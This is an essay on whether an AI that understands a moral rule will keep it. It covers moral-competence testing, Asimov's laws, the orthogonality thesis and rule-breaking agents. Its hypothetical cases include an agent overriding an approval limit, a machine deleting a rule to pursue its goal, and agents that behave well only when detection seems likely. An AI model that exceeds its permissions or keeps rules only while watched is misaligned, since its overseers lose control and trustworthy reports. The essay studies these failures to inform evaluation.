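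Being able to define a moral term is poor evidence of understanding it, even in people. Many slave owners knew what "cruel" meant and still misapplied it, so asking for a definition of cruelty would not be a keystone question. A model may misapply the word for different reasons, since slave owners had an interest in not seeing what they were doing and a model presumably has no such motive. Either way, a judge who wants to know whether a person or a model has grasped the rule against cruelty must ask about particular cases.

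### Testing for competence

In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, described in *Nature* how such tests might work. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them *because of* morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by reproducing what people usually say about a case, which would be a facsimile of moral reasoning. May, a philosopher, thinks that researchers who credit models with moral expertise have tested only performance.

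The distinction has practical consequences. Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide who receives a donated kidney, and the model's recommendations match the doctors' in 500 past cases. If the model ranks patients by medical need, it will probably still do well in an unusual case, but if it has learned that the doctors usually chose the patient with the longest file, it may make serious mistakes. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

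They recommend cases that a model is unlikely to have met, with features that invite the wrong answer. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes an example in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child will genetically be the son's half-sibling, which sounds like incest. But no relatives have had sex or conceived a child together, so the usual objections to incest do not apply. One may still worry about the arrangement, for instance about what to tell the child. But a model that condemned it *as incest* would be reacting to a resemblance, like the model in our example that reacted to the pub.

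Haas and colleagues also want researchers to repeat each case in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. They propose changing one detail at a time, using some details that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to your husband is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning his surprise party. A competent model's answer should change when the party is mentioned, but not when the day of the lie is changed from Monday to Tuesday.

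Nunes and colleagues have already done much of this for simple rules. They used new cases, changed the instructions and the scale, and varied wording and purpose separately, and the models did well. Their answers depended on the considerations that should affect them, which is evidence of competence in May's sense, at least for rules about dogs in restaurants and shoes indoors. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he says that future ones might be. There is much less evidence either way about competence with harder moral rules, where people dispute the purpose and the question does not state it.

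Those disputes also limit the tests. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that moral norms vary between cultures and suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations. An experimenter who asks a model whether a grown son may refuse to take in his elderly father cannot grade the answer without taking a side. She can still check whether the answer stays the same when the conversation takes place on Tuesday instead of Monday, because people in all of those cultures agree that the day doesn't matter.

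## Understanding a rule and keeping it

A machine that answered every version of a case correctly would understand the rule but might still break it, as people often break rules they understand. Some writers on AI nevertheless expect an intelligent machine to be safe because it would know what we mean by "do no harm". They argue that a machine that converses like a person understands the rule, that if it understands the rule it can apply it, and that if it can apply the rule it will keep it.

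Suppose a company gives its bills to an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software. The agent must pay every bill by Friday, but it may not pay any bill over £5,000 without a manager's approval. When we ask about the rule, the agent explains that approval protects the company from fraud, and it correctly picks out the sample bills that need approval. On Friday afternoon one large bill remains, and the manager is on a plane. If the agent pays it, the argument fails at its last step, from understanding the rule to keeping it.

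### The appeal of Asimov's laws

In his story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. The first, which Génova and colleagues discuss, forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. In the podcast *The Laws Of Robotics*, Bartneck (2021), a member of the Canterbury team, calls the laws "seductively simple" and reports that journalists and policymakers often say Asimov has already solved the problem of machine ethics.

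Asimov used the laws mainly to get his robots into trouble. DeBaets (2014) points out in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* that the laws make his robots do too much or too little, and don't settle what a robot should do when two people give it conflicting orders. She thinks the laws are more useful as a guide to what ordinary people expect of a robot.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more careful case for trusting a machine's understanding in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). He argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to add it. A robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp only in a television comedy, he says. Pinker does not propose governing machines by Asimov's laws, but if he is right, a machine clever enough to be dangerous would at least understand them.

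### From conversation to application

Language models have made it easier to believe that a machine can understand such rules. They rarely mistake "kill the light" for an order to shoot, and Searle's doubts about whether they really understand matter little to someone who only wants the lamp switched off. A test conversation still has to ask the machine to apply a rule to cases as well as explain it, because models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

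Applying a rule about harm takes more than knowing the word "harm". In 1994, *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* asked computer scientists how to define harm formally, how an agent could avoid causing it without endless calculation, and when an agent should stop a person from harming herself. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares written principles for AI to laws, which people have always found hard to apply consistently to new circumstances. It imagines GPT-4 running a lift under Asimov's laws. Even there, it would face hard cases, such as a man who seems drunk and wants to go up to the roof terrace.

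A machine may also lack the facts it needs to keep a rule. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard recalls an Asimov novel that shows how a criminal could divide a crime into tasks for several robots, so that none can see it is helping to harm someone. Hibbard also imagines a chief executive who tells an AI to maximise profits without harming anyone. The AI asks what she means by harm, and she finds she would have to understand its whole model of society to settle the trade-offs.

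In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen called machines capable of following moral principles, "let alone understanding them", a remote prospect. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy replied that looking for exact definitions is the wrong approach. He argued that negligence, for example, has no general criteria, and that the law sensibly leaves it to a jury. People who have the concept can recognise negligence case by case, although a tiny difference between two cases may change the verdict. Dancy suggested that networks might learn this from examples, as children do, and that engineers might then copy the skill from one machine to another, which is impossible with people.

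This is close to how language models did learn. They make mistakes, as juries do, but a machine that applied a rule about as well as a sensible person would be good enough for many purposes. Allen assumed that a machine would follow moral principles before it understood them. That order now seems wrong, because a language model can explain a principle very well and then fail to follow it.

### Loosemore's contradiction

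The argument's defenders usually have in mind famous stories about machines that take an order too literally. In one, a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, programmers train a machine to value smiling faces, and it fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. Hibbard objected in 2006 that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a picture from a face.

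Loosemore (2014) turned this into a general argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He thinks the stories assume a machine that reasons from explicit statements and never doubts its conclusions. But an intelligent machine would know that its concepts have vague boundaries, that new information can overturn old beliefs, and that it sometimes has to stop searching before it has found the best answer. It would therefore know that its reasoning can go wrong. If it planned to put people on a drip and its programmers protested, their protest would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. A machine that knew it was fallible but ignored this evidence would be contradicting itself.

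Loosemore predicts that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. It would become what he calls a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which many weak constraints influence one another until they settle on an answer. No single statement of a goal could then make the whole system go wrong. He remarks that nobody has built a generally intelligent machine of the rigid kind, whereas about seven billion people had intelligence of the flexible kind when he wrote.

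Loosemore was right to doubt that capable machines would reason from a short list of explicit statements. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on the whole context of a request, which is much closer to his flexible design. His claim of a contradiction is less convincing. He imagines the programmers telling the machine that a design error has made it act against their intentions, and says the stories make sense only if it replies "I don't care." He considers this reply absurd, but his opponents think a machine could give it without contradicting itself.

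### A machine that knows what we meant

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI safety, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He agreed that a very intelligent machine would know what we meant by an instruction, perhaps better than we did. But he argued that this knowledge is only one of the machine's beliefs, and the machine acts on its goals as well as its beliefs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same answer in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

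In the bill-paying example, the manager lands, sees the payment and says it was not what she wanted. If the agent's goal was to do what she wanted, it learns that it made a mistake, but if its goal was to clear the bills by Friday, it learns only that she is annoyed. In the second case, knowing that it can make mistakes gives the agent no reason to regret the payment, because the payment cleared the bill.

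According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, people are in a similar position with regard to evolution. We know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, yet we use contraception without feeling that we have misunderstood anything, because natural selection gave us sexual desire without making us want to serve its evolutionary purpose.

Pinker makes a similar point in his article, and it counts against his own conclusion. He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and infers that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate us. By the same reasoning, it need not want to respect our intentions. The ability to work out what a speaker intends may be part of intelligence, but a swindler uses that ability to deceive.

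Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply tell a machine to do what we mean, because they would first have to build a machine that acts on that instruction, while it was still too simple to help them. If they got it slightly wrong, the machine might later understand their error without having any reason to correct it. Loosemore discusses a similar case, in which a machine has to check its plans with its programmers and so rewires their brains to make them agree. He asks why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would operate on them first. The objection is fair, but it assumes that the programmers succeeded in making the machine consult people first, and Bensinger argues that they might fail.

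Bensinger was thinking of programmers who write a goal in code before the machine understands language. A language model, by contrast, first learns from text what people mean by "harm", and developers then train it to follow instructions. Some people therefore argue that the old worry is out of date, since these models both understand our instructions and carry them out as we intend. Others reply that the worry was always about whether a machine would care, and that understanding was never the hard part.

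The change of order helps because developers can now refer to harm in ordinary words instead of trying to define it. But training still does not settle which goal a model acquires. Suppose people give low ratings to every harmful answer they notice. A model would earn high ratings whether its goal was to avoid harm or only to avoid harm that a rater would notice. Like plus and quus, the two goals give the same results in all the recorded cases, and they differ only when the model can do harm that nobody will see.

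The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example of a rule that conflicts with a goal. A machine has to cure cancer without killing anyone. It could keep the rule and have a 50 per cent chance of success within five years, or remove the rule from its own program, kill everyone and be certain of ending cancer today. If its only goal is to end cancer, it will choose the second plan. The FAQ describes the rule as one the machine "doesn't understand or appreciate", which confuses failing to understand a rule with failing to care about it. A machine that thinks releasing a deadly virus doesn't count as killing has misunderstood the rule, and language models are unlikely to make that mistake. The example is more worrying if the machine understands the rule perfectly and treats it as an obstacle.

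### Whether moral judgement motivates

Bensinger and Bostrom's answer would face a problem if nobody could understand that an act was wrong without being moved to avoid it. Moral philosophers disagree about a closely related question. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to keep a promise is motivated to keep it, at least a little. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from something else, such as caring about the person she promised, so she could make the judgement without being motivated.

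The philosopher Michael Smith supports internalism by pointing out that people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do. If an argument convinces someone that she ought to vote for a different party, she will normally come to want to vote for it. Externalists can explain this by saying that most people want to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be. Smith thinks this gives an odd picture of good people, since a good person cares directly about her friends and not only about doing the right thing by them.

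Externalists can point to someone who says cruelty is wrong but doesn't care. R. M. Hare suggested that such a person may be using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. That explains some cases, but a severely depressed woman may really believe she ought to answer a friend's letter yet feel no inclination to do it. Many internalists therefore limit their claim to people who are thinking and choosing rationally.

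Yudkowsky included "moral internalism is false" in a list of premises about dangerous AI, to which the economist Caplan (2016) replied point by point. Yudkowsky does not need this premise, because a machine can know what its programmers would call harmful without making any moral judgement itself. Similarly, an anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids without thinking it wrong to eat them, and internalism does not imply that she will then avoid those foods.

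Internalism also would not save the argument if the machine did make moral judgements. A strong motive to finish a task can outweigh a slight motive to keep a rule. Sincerity is also hard to establish by conversation, as the psychopath who passes the Moral Turing Test shows. If sincere judgement requires motivation, we would have to know what motivates the machine before we could say that it sincerely judged anything wrong. Judging by its replies alone, it might be using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean only what other people call wrong.

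Caplan agrees that AI systems are not "automatically nice" but thinks this is a poor reason to worry, because people are not automatically nice either. He wants an argument that such systems have a real chance of being dangerous. That is reasonable, because showing that a machine could understand a rule and break it does not show that it probably will. Caplan expects the danger to come mainly from governments that build AI systems to be dangerous.

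In a comment under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after a machine passed an unrestricted Turing Test, one that tested every human ability that can be examined in an hour's conversation. He thinks a machine would have to be superhuman to pass as human in such a test. The San Diego games were far easier, so they do not test his prediction. He treats a pass as a sign of great ability, but it does not reassure him about how the machine would behave.

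### When keeping a rule has a cost

We can learn whether an agent keeps a rule only when it has something to gain by breaking it. Let *b* be what the agent gains by breaking the rule, *p* the chance that someone catches it, *c* the cost of being caught, and *w* the weight it gives to the rule for its own sake. The agent keeps the rule if

*w* + *pc* > *b*.

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 50. If the chance of being caught is one half, *pc* is 25, and even an agent that gives the rule no weight will keep it. If the chance falls to one in ten, *pc* is only 5, and the agent will keep the rule only if *w* is more than 5. A year of good behaviour under close supervision therefore doesn't show whether an agent respects the rule or only wants to avoid the penalty. A better understanding of people may even make the second kind of agent more dangerous, because it can judge more accurately when nobody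 will check.

Researchers also have to show that an agent that broke a rule had understood it. One way is to ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the action was a violation. Suppose that, in a hypothetical test, an agent breaks a rule in 30 trials out of 100, and the model later identifies 27 of those 30 actions as violations. Ignorance of the rule would then be a poor explanation for most of the violations. The result would show that being able to recognise a violation was not enough to prevent one. It would not prove that the agent broke the rule deliberately, because the agent may have lost sight of the rule while working on the task, as people do.

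Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" and a December 2025 benchmark of "outcome-driven constraint violations" both concern agents that recognise a constraint and break it. Such cases count against the last step of the argument, because even a low rate of them refutes the claim that being able to apply a rule guarantees keeping it.

How often an agent breaks a rule in ordinary use matters more to someone deciding whether to use it, and contrived scenarios are a poor guide to that rate. Researchers have to make the task conflict with the rule, and they may leave the agent few honest ways to succeed. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 30 per cent of such conflicts, but only one ordinary task in 1,000 involves a conflict. It would then break the rule in three tasks out of 10,000, or 300 times a day at a company that runs a million tasks a day. A model may also respond to signs that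 a scenario is artificial. It might then behave better than usual because it treats the scenario as a test, or worse because it treats it as fiction.

Even a clear failure may not show which step of the argument broke down. Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it does not reliably stay within what it has permission to do. The model may misjudge where its permission ends, or it may know and go further anyway. Clearer instructions might fix the first fault but would do little about the second.

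### Principles in writing

AI companies write rules for their models in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers train it on the results. Anthropic's 2026 constitution continues this approach, and OpenAI has trained models to reason about written policies.

These methods rely on a model's ability to understand a text written for people and work out what it implies in a new case. Without that ability, there would be little point in writing the principles in English. The training is meant to make the model act on what it has read. If understanding were enough, a developer would only need to show the model the document once.

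To find out whether such training works, researchers have to measure whether a robot keeps the rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tests judgement instead. It gives models a scene, a description of the context and an instruction, and asks whether carrying out the instruction would be desirable. It then compares people's answers with those the models give with and without a written constitution. The constitutions include Asimov's laws. This is a good way to find out whether written principles improve a robot's judgement, but better scores would not show that the robot was more likely to keep the rules, because a robot that judged every instruction correctly could still carry out a bad one.

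A test of whether an agent keeps a rule would give it the same conflicts before and after training and count the violations. The test would also need new conflicts, because the agent might learn to behave well only in situations like those it trained on. Some of the new conflicts should make detection seem unlikely, because an agent that follows the rule only to avoid the penalty will then behave differently from one that gives weight to the rule itself.

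Training may not have to give a machine perfect values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that even a small flaw could be disastrous in a machine that pursued long-term goals of its own as hard as it could. It recommends instead building machines that follow instructions in safe ways, because this leaves more room for error. Safety then depends mostly on whether the machine is disposed to reject options such as escaping human control. A machine with slightly odd views about friendship or art could still be safe if it firmly refused such options.

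DeBaets wants more than this from a moral agent. She argues that intelligence doesn't automatically produce morality, and that a machine would have to be built to want to be good. It would also have to set rules aside when the situation called for it, because a machine that only followed rules would be "a slave to programming". This fits what it means to understand a rule, but it makes it harder to check whether the machine keeps the rule. Suppose the unpaid bill is from the firm that supplies oxygen to a hospital, and deliveries will stop tonight. An agent that pays without waiting for the manager may have recognised a real exception, but an agent that only wants to clear its list can describe an ordinary bill as an emergency. If the company cannot tell these agents apart by their explanations, it may prefer one that always waits for the manager, even though waiting will sometimes be wrong.
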